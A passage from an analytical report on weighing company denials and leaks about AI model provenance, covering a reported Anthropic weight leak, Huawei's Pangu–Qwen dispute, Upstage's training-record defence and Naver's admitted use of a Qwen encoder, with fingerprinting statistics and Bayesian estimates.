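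Thompson was investigating a fake Anthropic blog post, circulating on 2 April, that presented both leaks as an elaborate April Fools' prank with invented documents and code. When Lead Stories asked about the post, Anthropic replied the same day with almost exactly the statement it had given reporters on Tuesday, which contradicted the hoax without mentioning it. The episode is relevant to numbat because Anthropic responded to a false story, although it already had a suitable answer written.

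### What the record implies about numbat

An observer might conclude from March that Anthropic usually confirms real leaks and often ignores false ones. If, to use invented figures, the probability of silence is 0.1 if numbat is real and 0.7 if it is fake, the likelihood ratio for "real" is 0.1 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.14. Somebody who thought the leak 10% likely to be real would lower that to 1.6% after Anthropic stayed silent. This is the opposite of unravelling, because the firm's habit of admitting bad news makes its silence count against the leak.

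The conclusion depends heavily on the 0.1 probability of silence for a real leak. The next table varies that figure and keeps the probability of silence for a fake at 0.7.

| Probability of silence if the leak is real | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 10%, afterwards | Starting from 50%, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.36 | 3.8% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 7.4% | 42% |
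| 0.9 | 1.29 | 12.5% | 56% |

Two acknowledgements can't justify putting the chance of silence as low as 0.1. A firm that kept quiet about half its leaks would still acknowledge two in a row a quarter of the time. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a short record, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real results. Two acknowledgements out of two then count as three out of four, which gives a 0.25 chance of silence. Only a record of at least eight out of eight would bring that down to 0.1. The record probably also overstates how often Anthropic acknowledges leaks, because it would not include any that Anthropic successfully kept quiet about.

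The March leaks were also easier to admit than numbat would be. The drafts were in Anthropic's own data store and the code came in Anthropic's own software, so a denial would have been absurd, whereas the origin of the numbat files is disputed. Reporters also asked the company directly about the March leaks. No outlet seems to have reported asking it about numbat, and a company that answers questions may still not volunteer statements about files uploaded by strangers. If nobody asked, silence is likely whether or not the files came from Anthropic, and the ratio moves towards 1.

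Stolen weights would be much more serious than a packaging mistake. Anthropic could not reassure customers that there had been no security breach, and investigators might ask it to say nothing while they looked for the thief. Confirmation would also draw attention to the files, as a takedown notice can. 凤凰网 noted that the company was close to going public, when lawyers tend to examine every statement. These reasons make the last two rows of the table more realistic than they would have been for leaked code, and in the last row silence is slight evidence that the leak is real.

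The closest precedent is from April 2026, when outsiders gained access to the restricted model Claude Mythos Preview, but not to its weights. According to Fortune, Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through a supplier's systems, which neither confirmed nor denied the report. Anthropic did not immediately reply to Fortune, and a reader who knew only that would have thought the company was silent. Anthropic was still willing to discuss a real security problem, but more guardedly than in March.

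That the files stayed online is somewhat better evidence of a hoax than the lack of a statement. If they were real, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to get them removed quickly, and could have approached Hugging Face privately. Removal would also have done more to limit their spread than it did for LLaMA or the Claude Code source, since very few people can store 7.72 terabytes, let alone share them. 凤凰网 was still directing readers to the repository on 3 November, at least two days after it appeared, and reported no removal. Two days is weak evidence, because Anthropic may not have noticed the page or Hugging Face may have been slow to act, but it fits a hoax better than a theft. So does the description, since every detail in it that anyone has checked was available to an outsider.

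## Huawei's denial that Pangu Pro MoE came from Alibaba's Qwen, 2025

In July 2025, an anonymous group claimed that Huawei had built its model Pangu Pro MoE on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Huawei denied it a day later. Both companies had published their models' weights, so outsiders could test the claim without relying on the group's word or Huawei's.

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture of experts with 72 billion weights, on 30 June, according to BiaNews' *Suspected of "plagiarizing" Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, Huawei Pangu team responds officially* (2025). On 4 July a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub arguing that Huawei had made the model by "upcycling" Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. Upcycling means copying an ordinary model's weights into a larger mixture of experts and then training the result further. Huawei denied this on 5 July, according to The Star's *Huawei's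 AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025).

### The attention-matrix fingerprint

Each layer of a language model has an attention component, which relates the tokens in a text to one another. It uses four matrices (tables of weights), called query, key, value and output. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, a 2025 HonestAGI paper by Yoon, Chun and colleagues, compares how widely the weights in these matrices vary from layer to layer.

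The first step is to take the query matrix from one layer and calculate the standard deviation of all its weights, a measure of their spread. Doing this for every layer gives a sequence, so a model with 48 layers has 48 numbers for its query matrices. Yoon and colleagues then subtract the sequence's average and divide by its standard deviation, which leaves only the shape of the curve. If the other model has a different number of layers, they stretch the shorter sequence to match. Finally, they calculate the correlation between the two sequences:

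ρ = corr(spread by layer in model A, spread by layer in model B)

A value of 1 means the two curves rise and fall in exact proportion, and a value of 0 means they have no linear relationship. The key, value and output matrices go through the same process.

For Pangu and Qwen 2.5 14B, the correlations were 0.867 for query, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, an average of 0.927. In a comparison of 12 models, most pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and pairs within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. Yoon and colleagues also checked models of known ancestry, and found almost identical curves for Llama 3.1 70B and a version that NVIDIA had fine-tuned. The most relevant comparison was between a small Qwen model and the mixture of experts that Alibaba had upcycled from it. Yoon and colleagues called those curves strongly similar but gave no correlation.

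The fingerprint has the advantage that shuffling the weights within a matrix does not change their spread. But it reduces millions of weights to one number per matrix, so two models can match even if they have no weights in common. Developers who use similar designs and training methods may end up with similar curves. Neighbouring layers also tend to be alike, so 48 layers provide much less evidence than 48 independent measurements would.

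The paper has its own weaknesses. Yoon and colleagues treat the high output correlation as especially strong evidence because output matrices usually change most in further training, but if so, a derived model should have its lowest correlation there. Their explanation for why Pangu uses a different tokenizer from Qwen begins "We guess". They give Pangu's training data as 13 trillion tokens in one place and 15 trillion in another. Three preprints in the reference list, supposedly from different months, have serial numbers with consecutive endings, which suggests that somebody invented them. These problems don't change the correlations, which anyone could recalculate, but they are a reason to check the rest of the paper carefully.

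### How unusual is 0.927?

The accusation was sound only if unrelated models rarely score so high. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues published scores on the same measure for 27 pairs of independently trained models, and five of the pairs scored above 0.927. The table compares some of their results with HonestAGI's figure for Pangu.

| Pair | Relationship | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen 2.5 14B | Disputed | 0.927 |
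| Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek LLM 7B | Independent | 0.956 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B | Independent | 0.952 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B | Independent | 0.931 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 7B | Independent | 0.492 |
| Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B | Same series | 0.984 |
| Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B | Same series | 0.986 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B and its Instruct version | Shared base | 1.000 |

Only 12 of the 27 independent pairs fell in HonestAGI's range of 0.3 to 0.7, and all 12 of those included Falcon 7B or Google's Gemma 7B. The other six models have designs close to Llama's, and the 14 pairs among them all scored at least 0.745. The normal score for an independent pair therefore depends heavily on which models are compared.

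If an upcycled model were certain to score at least 0.927, the likelihood ratio for such a score would be 27 ÷ 5, or 5.4, using all the independent pairs, and 2.8 using only the 14 pairs with similar designs. An observer who had thought it 10% likely that Pangu derived from Qwen would then think it 38% likely with the first ratio or 24% likely with the second. Either probability would justify an investigation but not an accusation of plagiarism.

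Even these ratios may overstate the support for HonestAGI's claim. Every shared-base pair scored at least 0.997, so Pangu's score was closer to those of the unrelated models. But those pairs involved ordinary fine-tuning, and trillions of tokens of further training could lower the score. The closest comparison may be Mistral 7B and Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, which scored 0.986. Chen and colleagues class them only as members of the same series, but a second measure, which compares the weights more directly, suggests that the two models share weights. This pair scored 0.67 on that measure, and no other same-series pair scored more than 0.09.

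Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, found that HonestAGI's measure gave the right answer 99.6% of the time on LeaFBench, a benchmark of model ancestry. This result is compatible with Chen and colleagues' and does not by itself vindicate HonestAGI. A cutoff of 0.99 would correctly separate all of Chen and colleagues' shared-base pairs from the others, but it would also class Pangu and Qwen as unrelated. Zhang and Goldstein also point out that LeaFBench lacks models enlarged from smaller ones, which is what HonestAGI accused Huawei of making.

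Their own method is more direct. It compares the two models' token tables (the rows of numbers for each token), using only the tokens that both models have. They calculate the rotation that best turns one table into the other, then find the one-to-one pairing of columns that agrees with it most closely. If the agreement is *c* and each table has *n* columns, the probability of so close a match between unrelated models is roughly at most

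p = n! × e^(−c²/2)

The factor *n*! accounts for the number of possible pairings. For unrelated models *c* is small, but for related ones it grows in proportion to *n*, so *p* becomes extremely small. It was 10⁻³⁶¹⁰⁴⁹ for the small Qwen model and the mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba upcycled from it, the pair that HonestAGI had also examined.

This method can also detect a connection after a change of tokenizer. Zhang and Goldstein threw away another small Qwen model's token table, gave the model a different tokenizer and trained it again. After 1.6 billion tokens, they could not detect the connection with the original. After 3.3 billion, *p* was 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰, and after 4.8 billion they matched all 896 columns correctly. Pangu's different tokenizer therefore does not prove that the model is independent of Qwen, and it probably would not have hidden a connection.

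Zhang and Goldstein included Pangu among 25 models in a further comparison, but listed it under "Models of unclear origin" and gave no figure for its match with Qwen. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that combines four measures and raised no false alarms on 107 pairs of unrelated models. It cites the Pangu dispute as one reason for building the tool, but reports no verdict on Pangu. It also says that no neutral party could recompute HonestAGI's numbers. That seems too strong, since the weights were public and the calculation takes a few lines of code.

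### Huawei's statement, phrase by phrase

Noah's Ark Lab, Huawei's AI research division, issued the denial in a post on the Chinese messaging service WeChat. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei’s AI Lab Fends Off Accusations It Copied Rival Models* (2025) called this an unusual step for a secretive laboratory. The table lists the post's main points, as translated by BiaNews and by Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*.

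| What Huawei stated | What it addresses | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei developed and trained the model on its Ascend hardware | Where the training happened | Which weights the training started from |
| The model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" | Further training of a competitor's model | Reuse of only some weights, distillation, or descent through an earlier Huawei model |
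| The team had made "key innovations in architecture design and technical features" | The model's design | Where the weights came from |
| The team had followed the licences of the open-source code it used | Program code | Which projects the code came from |

The second point is the actual denial. On a natural reading, it covers upcycling, which involves further training of a copied model. It does not cover distillation, but HonestAGI had not alleged that. It also does not clearly rule out a model that took only its attention matrices from Qwen, or one that started from an older Huawei model derived from Qwen. Huawei may not have intended any of these gaps, and a translation is a poor basis for arguing over single words.

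Some reports made the denial sound broader. The Decoder and the Chinese technology site TMTPost (zhangxinyue, 2025) reported that Huawei had trained the model "from scratch", which would rule out any inherited weights, including those from an older Huawei model. BiaNews's close translation of the main sentence has only "developed and trained", and Reuters does not quote "from scratch" either.

Huawei conceded that it had used other developers' code. Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reported that the model "referenced other open-source codes according to related standards", and Reuters noted that Huawei did not name the models it had drawn on. The concession was hard to avoid because, according to zhangxinyue, the accusers had found the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" in Huawei's released files.

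That notice is weaker evidence than it looks, because it concerns only the program code used to run a model, and a developer can borrow the code while training entirely new weights. A company that had copied Qwen's weights would probably have used Qwen's code too, so the notice is consistent with both accounts. Open-source licences commonly require such notices to stay in place, and a company trying to hide a copied model would have had good reason to delete them.

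No report of the statement mentions any evidence released with it or any explanation for the correlation. Huawei could have published checkpoints from the first days of training. These would have been informative because an upcycled model starts out very close to its parent, while a model trained from scratch starts out resembling no other model. Huawei could also have released its training logs, as the Korean company Upstage did with its records when it denied a similar accusation in 2026.

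The people who set up the training knew what they had started from, so the laboratory did not need a forensic test to know whether Pangu Pro MoE came from Qwen. But those people were also the ones accused, and if the laboratory's management simply asked them and passed on the reply, its statement was no more reliable than theirs.

### The anonymous insider

On 6 July somebody claiming to work on Pangu at Noah's Ark Lab published a long account on GitHub, which soon spread to Chinese forums. The account, 盘古之殇 (roughly, "The Tragedy of Pangu"), opens with details meant to prove the writer's identity. It names current and former managers, explains the teams' military-style names, and describes trips to Suzhou, where staff worked on Saturdays and once got crayfish with their afternoon tea.

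These details are decent evidence that the writer had worked at Huawei or knew someone who had. They are much weaker evidence that the writer knew how colleagues had trained a particular model, because hundreds of people may have known about things like the crayfish.

One of the writer's more specific allegations concerns a different model, with 135 billion weights. The writer claims that another laboratory at Huawei presented this model as an improved version of an older Pangu model, and that an internal analysis showed it to be Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 110B with extra layers and further training. If true, this would make it more plausible that Pangu Pro MoE came from Qwen 2.5 14B, but would not show that it did. The writer also describes Pangu teams replacing the tokenizers of existing models, which somewhat supports HonestAGI's guess.

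An employee who made such claims openly would risk being fired or sued, which would make the account more credible. Anonymity removes most of that risk and so makes the account somewhat less credible. The writer also complains bitterly about the other laboratory, and that resentment could be a motive to reveal wrongdoing or to exaggerate it. Documents from the internal analysis would have been far more useful than descriptions of the office.

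Inside Telecom's *Huawei Asserts AI Models' Domestic Following Whistleblower* reported that Huawei declined to comment on the account, and that the account's author did not answer questions from the *South China Morning Post*, which Alibaba owns. Huawei's refusal need not be an admission, because it had publicly denied HonestAGI's claim about Pangu Pro MoE the day before, and companies often refuse to discuss allegations from supposed employees. But since Huawei did not comment on the account, its denial should not be taken to cover the 135-billion-weight model.

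### Alibaba's silence

Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. Its silence could seem significant because its engineers know Qwen better than anyone outside the company and could have compared the two models' weights within days.

However, Alibaba had little reason to speak, whatever it found. If Pangu derived from Qwen, an accusation would have started a public fight with one of China's largest technology companies over a model that Alibaba gave away. Other people were already making the accusation, and Qwen was getting the credit. If Pangu was independent, Alibaba would have gained nothing by clearing a competitor's name. Silence was therefore likely in both cases, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Reuters reported only that Alibaba had not responded immediately, which does not show that the company had investigated and decided to say nothing.

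A statement from Alibaba would have been more informative than Huawei's denial. Alibaba had an obvious interest in claiming that Pangu came from Qwen, so that claim would have needed evidence from the weights. But a statement that the models were unrelated would have been easy to believe, because it would have gone against Alibaba's interest.

### What each side stood to gain

Huawei used Pangu Pro MoE to promote its Ascend chips, an alternative to NVIDIA's processors, and described Pangu as the first model of its kind trained on them. In their technical report, Guo, Li and colleagues wrote that Ascend chips could train a leading model with fewer than 100 billion weights, and that Pangu outperformed Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. If Huawei had started from Qwen, Alibaba would already have done much of the expensive training, and Pangu would have been much weaker evidence of what Ascend could do.

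Huawei also had a reputation for lagging behind its rivals in language models, according to Reuters, and had released Pangu to encourage developers to adopt its technology. Admitting that the model came from Qwen would have damaged that effort a few days after it began, so the denial was in Huawei's interest whether or not it was true.

HonestAGI's interests are unknown because nobody has established who its members are. The paper lists six names, and Yoon and colleagues declare no outside funding or competing interests. But Reuters could not reach the group or find out who was behind it, and zhangxinyue reported that the unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. The members could have been researchers promoting a new method, competitors, or Huawei employees with a grievance. They may have had good reasons to hide, but anonymity also protected their reputations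 if they were wrong.

The accusers' anonymity hardly matters for the correlation itself, because anyone can check it using the public weights. It matters more for their choice of comparison models, which made 0.927 look exceptional, and for their claims about what people did and knew, which no fingerprint could support. Yoon and colleagues accused Huawei of fabricating its technical report and wrote that the model's main contributors were "probably aware of their misconduct".

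The Decoder reported that the analysis had disappeared from GitHub but survived in an internet archive. Without knowing who removed it or why, readers cannot treat its removal as a retraction. Another GitHub repository, *LLM Fingerprint*, presented the 0.927 figure under the heading "Bombshell Discovery" but credited it to the original researchers, so it was not independent confirmation.

### How far the denial should move a reader

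Huawei had such strong reasons to deny that Pangu Pro MoE was derived from Qwen that it might have done so whether or not the denial was true. If the probability of a denial was 0.95 for an independent model and 0.9 for a derived one, a reader who had thought derivation 30% likely would lower that only to 29%.

The public weights make the denial somewhat more credible, because a false one risked exposure by anyone who compared the two models' files. If that risk lowered the chance that Huawei would deny a true accusation to 0.6, the same reader would end at 21%. The discount should not be much larger, because exposure depends on somebody running a convincing test and on people believing the result. HonestAGI's test was weak enough that Huawei could have dismissed it whether or not the accusation was true.

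A direct comparison of the weights could provide much stronger evidence. A match as strong as the one Zhang and Goldstein found for Alibaba's own upcycled model would show that Pangu and Qwen shared weights, despite Huawei's denial. Finding no match would support Huawei, but less decisively, because Zhang and Goldstein warn that a developer could evade the first stage of their test by deliberately scrambling the weights.

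## Upstage's denial backed by training records, 2026

In January 2026 the South Korean startup Upstage denied that it had built Solar Open 100B on GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai). Upstage showed its training records to an audience the day after the accusation, and the accuser apologised the day after that. Huawei had released no training records with its 2025 denial about Pangu Pro MoE.

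### Why any entrant would have denied it

Solar Open was Upstage's entry in a contest organised by South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry wanted a "sovereign" model that the country could use without depending on American or Chinese companies. In August 2025 it chose five teams for a 200 billion won programme, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Five Leading Consortiums, Including Naver and LG, Selected*. The other four were Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom and NC AI. Contestants could also use government-funded chips, and Upstage could hardly have afforded to train a model of this size without them.

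Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project* explains that the ministry's call for entries required a domestic model, with the team doing everything from design to pretraining. A fine-tuned foreign model did not qualify, so Upstage would have lost its place if it had said that Solar Open came from GLM. KoreaTechDesk reported that the company was also preparing to list on the stock market.

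Upstage had so much at stake that it would probably have denied the charge even if it were true, so a denial without supporting evidence would have been about as weak as Huawei's.

### The accusation

Ko Suk-hyun, the chief executive of Sionic AI, made the accusation on 1 January, two days after Upstage unveiled the model. Ko had compared the two models' normalization layers. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko reported 96.8% similarity in certain sections.

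A normalization layer rescales the numbers passing through a model to keep training stable. In Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air, each of these layers has 4,096 multipliers. They usually start at 1 and change during training, but most stay positive and fairly close to one another.

Ko's measure was cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*:

cos = Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

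Cosine similarity is 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other. Lists of positive numbers point in roughly the same direction, so they score highly even if they rise and fall in unrelated ways. The Pearson correlation removes this effect by subtracting each list's average before making the same calculation. The table shows both measures for some invented lists of four multipliers.

| List | Values | Cosine with model A | Pearson with model A |
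|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9, 1.1, 0.9, 1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unrelated model B | 0.9, 0.9, 1.1, 1.1 | 0.990 | 0 |
| Model A after further training | 0.91, 1.10, 0.90, 1.09 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

Model B's cosine similarity with model A is 0.99, although their patterns are unrelated. In general, if two unrelated lists each have a standard deviation that is a fraction *c* of their average, their cosine similarity is about 1/(1 + *c*²). A *c* of 10% gives 0.99, and 18% gives 0.968. Two models with no common ancestry could therefore easily produce Ko's figure of 0.968.

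### The accuser's second analysis

Ko's company, Sionic AI, later reached the same conclusion in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, which compares both measures on four models. These include INTELLECT-3, which another developer fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air, and Phi, an unrelated Microsoft model.

| Pair | Relationship | Cosine | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open 100B and GLM-4.5-Air | Disputed | 0.95 on average, 0.99 in the closest layer | 0.01 |
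| GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 | Derived | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Solar Open 100B and Phi | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and Phi | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |

By the original measure, Solar Open was at least as similar to Microsoft's model as to GLM. Sionic AI also compared layers in different positions. If Upstage had started from GLM, Solar Open's tenth layer should look more like GLM's tenth than GLM's thirtieth. But the average cosine similarity was barely higher for layers in the same position (0.950) than for all other pairings (0.940).

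This refutes the original argument, but it does not prove that Solar Open is independent. INTELLECT-3 had only been fine-tuned, and a much longer retraining might weaken the correlation. Someone hiding a copy could also shuffle the 4,096 positions, which can be done without changing the model's answers and would lower the Pearson correlation to about zero. Sionic AI accepts that normalization layers cannot settle the question either way and recommends methods that use more of the model.

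### The public session of 2 January

Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, answered the accusation in Gangnam, Seoul, in front of about 70 people from industry and government. Digital Today reported that about 2,000 more watched live on YouTube. Kim argued that normalization layers always look alike under cosine similarity. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations* reported that Upstage had repeated the comparison using the Pearson correlation and found no matching pattern. Sionic AI's later figures support this.

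Some of Kim's other arguments were weaker. Kim said the disputed layers make up only about 0.0004% of the model, which is roughly right, since 48 layers with two sets of 4,096 multipliers each come to about 393,000 of the model's 102 billion weights. But Kim then claimed that the other 99.9996% was completely different from other models, which does not follow, because Ko's comparison had not covered it. KoreaTechDesk made a bigger error, reporting that only 0.0004% of the weights matched GLM's. A small sample can still be good evidence. If those 393,000 multipliers had matched GLM's as closely as INTELLECT-3's did, Upstage's denial would have been hard to believe.

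Kim also compared the tokenizers. Solar Open's has 196,000 tokens, GLM's has about 150,000, and they share about 80,000. Kim gave the overlap as 41% and said that tokenizers from the same family usually share more than 70%. The 41% is a share of Solar Open's vocabulary, and the overlap is 53% of GLM's smaller one. Both figures suggest that Upstage made its own tokenizer, but a developer can replace the tokenizer of a copied model, as Zhang and Goldstein did in their experiments. Sionic AI lists 48 layers for Solar Open and 46 for GLM, so Upstage cannot have only fine-tuned GLM, though it could also have added layers.

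By then Ko had deleted the original report and was instead claiming that Upstage had used most of GLM's training code without crediting it. Kim replied that major developers do not publish their training code, so Upstage could not have reused it. Upstage had borrowed some published code for running the model, under a licence that allowed this, and corrected the wording of its credit. Like the Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's files, borrowed code of this kind can accompany entirely new weights.

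The training records were much more relevant to whether the model was derived from another. Kim showed logs, checkpoints and curves of the model's progress over about three months, and called them a "parenting diary". The curves showed error starting high, as it does in an untrained model, and falling gradually while scores rose on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. The audience could question Kim, but the press reports do not name anyone outside Upstage who examined the files that day.

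Ko apologised on 3 January for going public "before conducting further internal and cross-verification". An accuser's retraction is normally good evidence because it goes against the accuser's own interest. This one came after Kim had demanded an apology in front of government officials, and some people apologise under such pressure without changing their minds. Sionic AI's second analysis is better evidence than the apology because anyone can recalculate it from the public weights.

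The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, praised both sides on Facebook the same day and wrote that he saw a bright future for Korean AI. The post should carry little weight as evidence about the model, because his own department was paying for Solar Open and its evaluation of the five entries had not yet begun.

### Which records are hard to forge

A training log records the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A model that starts from random weights spreads its guesses almost evenly, so with 196,000 tokens its first loss should be close to

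ln(196,000) ≈ 12.2

A trained model's loss is typically around 2. If Upstage had continued training GLM with GLM's own tokenizer, the loss would have started near 2. With a new tokenizer, it would have started much higher, because the model would have had to learn what the new tokens meant, but then fallen unusually fast, because the copied layers were already trained. How fast the loss fell in the first days is therefore more informative than where it started.

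Anyone can draw a curve on a slide, but checkpoints are much harder to invent because an examiner can run them. Each one should produce the loss logged for that date, and the last should lead to the company's published model. The examiner can also load a checkpoint, repeat the next stretch of training on the recorded data and see whether the result is close to the following checkpoint. Repeating one day of a three-month run takes about a ninetieth of the original computing.

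The beginning of training is the best part to repeat. If the first checkpoint contains only random numbers, and each later one follows from the one before, another company's weights could not have come in at any point. A forger could train briefly from random weights and then switch to a copy of GLM, but the weights would change abruptly between two checkpoints. Blending the two models gradually would probably ruin the model halfway through, and the loss would jump.

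Dates need support from outside the company, since anyone can change the date of a file on their own computer. Upstage had logged its runs with Weights & Biases, an American company whose service attaches a time to each record. That time shows only when the service received the record, and a program can send invented figures as easily as real ones. *How Upstage proved the origin of their leading AI model*, a marketing piece by Weights & Biases, therefore overstates the evidence when it describes the records as proof that Upstage had produced each version independently. But a forger would have had to start sending invented figures months before anybody made an accusation, and then produce checkpoints that matched them. Upstage had one day between Ko's post and the session, far too little time to fabricate a convincing set of checkpoints for a model of this size.

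Whoever ran the government's chips could also check the logs by comparing the computing recorded in them with the chips' use, though no report mentions such a comparison.

A forger with enough money could still train a second model from scratch and keep its records, but that would cost as much as doing the work honestly. Distillation is a more practical loophole, because a model that learned from GLM's outputs but started from random weights would have genuine checkpoints and loss curves. Only the training data would reveal the distillation. Upstage's records therefore answer Ko's original charge that the company reused GLM's weights, but they don't show whether it used GLM's outputs.

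Training records should make a developer's denial more convincing if other people have examined them thoroughly. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 90% of honest firms and 5% of copiers could produce records that pass a thorough examination. A reader who had thought derivation 30% likely would lower that estimate to about 2% after the records passed. If the firm only displayed its records on a screen, perhaps half of copiers could produce something plausible, and the reader's estimate would fall only to 19%.

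### Naver Cloud's partial admission

Naver Cloud, part of the Korean internet company Naver, faced a similar accusation in the same month and admitted part of it. Its entry could interpret images as well as text, using a vision encoder, a component that turns pictures into numbers the language model can use. Lee (2026) reported in *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* that a developer had found a cosine similarity of 99.51% between the encoder's weights and those of an encoder from Alibaba's Qwen models. The Pearson correlation was at least 98.98%. Solar Open's correlation with GLM had been about 1%, so the test that cleared Upstage of the original charge gave strong evidence against Naver.

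Naver acknowledged that the encoder came from Qwen. It compared the encoder to an optic nerve and insisted that the model's "brain", the part that handles language and reasoning, was entirely its own work. Venture Square quoted Naver as calling the encoder a "verified external module", chosen for efficiency and compatibility.

Naver's admission added little to what people already knew, because the weights were public and the match was too plain to deny credibly. Otherwise it would normally have been strong evidence, since it threatened Naver's place in the contest. Naver's claim about the rest of the model served its own interests, and admitting an obvious fact does not make that claim much more believable. The claim needs separate support, such as records of the language model's training.

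Naver and the ministry also gave different accounts of how the company had used the encoder. Naver wrote in its technical report on the model, *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), that it had adopted the encoder's design from Qwen2.5-VL and that the encoder "remains unfrozen throughout training", meaning that its weights continued to change. According to a translated transcript in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), the ministry said that Naver had used the weights as they were, "in a frozen state". A frozen copy should match its original exactly, so a correlation of 98.98% fits Naver's account somewhat better, unless the comparison used a slightly different version of Qwen's encoder. But even on Naver's account, the encoder started from weights that Alibaba had trained.

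### What the ministry checked

The ministry announced its first results on 15 January. According to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026), it defined an original model by technical, policy and ethical criteria. Technically, a team had to train the whole model from newly initialized weights, with its own design and data, though it could use open-source tools. The policy criterion required Korea to control the model without restrictions from a foreign licence, and the ethical criterion covered openness and respect for open-source licences. The vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, said a team using an existing open model had to "completely reset the weights" and rebuild them with its own data.

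Ten specialists from outside the ministry examined the teams' technical reports and training logs. Their review counted for 35 of 100 points, with 40 for benchmarks and 25 for the opinions of 49 experienced users. LG AI Research came first with 90.2. NC AI fell short on benchmarks and was eliminated. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026) reported that NC AI would have been the only team eliminated on scores alone, but the ministry also disqualified Naver Cloud because of the encoder.

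Naver had explained that it had its own encoder and that the borrowed one was a small part of the model. The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) reported that the ministry ignored this explanation because Naver gave it after the evaluation had started. Naver accepted the decision and declined to re-enter.

Upstage and SK Telecom passed. The specialists criticised both for how they had credited open-source work, but the ministry treated this as an ethical shortcoming and let them continue. Ko's second complaint, about missing credit, therefore had some merit, even though the first was wrong.

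The ministry's verdict is better evidence for Upstage than the minister's Facebook post, because specialists had read the logs first. The ministry had also just removed Naver, a favourite, so it was evidently willing to embarrass a team it had funded. But according to the ministry, Naver had disclosed the borrowed weights in its own technical report, so its removal does not show that the panel could have caught a team that hid its borrowing. The ministry published neither the panel's findings on the logs nor any team's score except LG's, and no report mentions the panel rerunning any part of the training.

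Some academics thought the ministry had chosen the wrong standard. Lee Kyung-jeon of Kyung Hee University told Digital Today that what matters is having the right to modify and run a model independently, whoever first trained it. This would be a sensible rule for a government worried about losing access to foreign technology. It would also weaken the incentive to lie, since an entrant could admit to using Qwen's weights and stay in the contest. The ministry kept its rule but promised more detailed scoring, with marks depending on how much of the training a team had done itself.

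After Naver was disqualified from the main contest, a group led by Naver Cloud still won a separate government contract for a cybersecurity model in September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026). Upstage survived the second round of the main contest in August, according to Lee's *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026). The ministry expects to name two finalists in February 2027.

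The early records also matter for Upstage's next model. In the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company disclosed that about 2.3% of that model's weights, nearly 6 billion of 250 billion, had started as weights from Solar Open 1. If Solar Open 1 had come from GLM, its successor would have inherited weights from GLM too, and even perfect records for the second model alone would not reveal it.

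### The price of showing records

A company has to save its training records before anyone asks for them. One copy of Solar Open's weights, at 16 bits per weight, takes up about 204 gigabytes, so 100 checkpoints would need about 20 terabytes, and considerably more with the extra data needed to resume training exactly. A company that can train such a model can afford the storage, but somebody must organise the files and be able to explain them at short notice. Upstage could answer within a day partly because a government-funded project had already required detailed records. A developer that deleted its early checkpoints to save space may be just as honest but unable to produce them, so missing records are only weak evidence of copying.

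The loss of secrecy is usually the greater drawback. Competitors can learn from detailed logs which settings worked, which experiments failed and how efficiently the company used its chips, and a full check also requires the training data. Upstage had less to lose than most companies because it had already published the model's weights and was describing its methods in technical reports. A company that sells access to a secret model would reveal far more by holding a similar session.

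Such a company could show its records to a few examiners under a confidentiality agreement, much as the contestants gave their logs to the ministry's panel. The public would learn only the examiners' conclusion, and would have to judge whether the examiners were competent and independent, and how much the company had let them see.

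## False claims of ownership and how a true owner can prove its claim

Upstage had to show that its model had not come from another company. A developer whose weights turn up on a public website may instead have to prove that it made the model, since anyone who downloads the file can rename it and claim it as their own.

A false claim of ownership can bring attention, investment, and licence fees from people who believe it. Other claimants want to get rid of a competitor, so they falsely accuse it of copying their model and demand that it withdraw the supposed copy. They need only a test that wrongly reports a match, not a stolen file.

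### The Llama3-V claim, 2024

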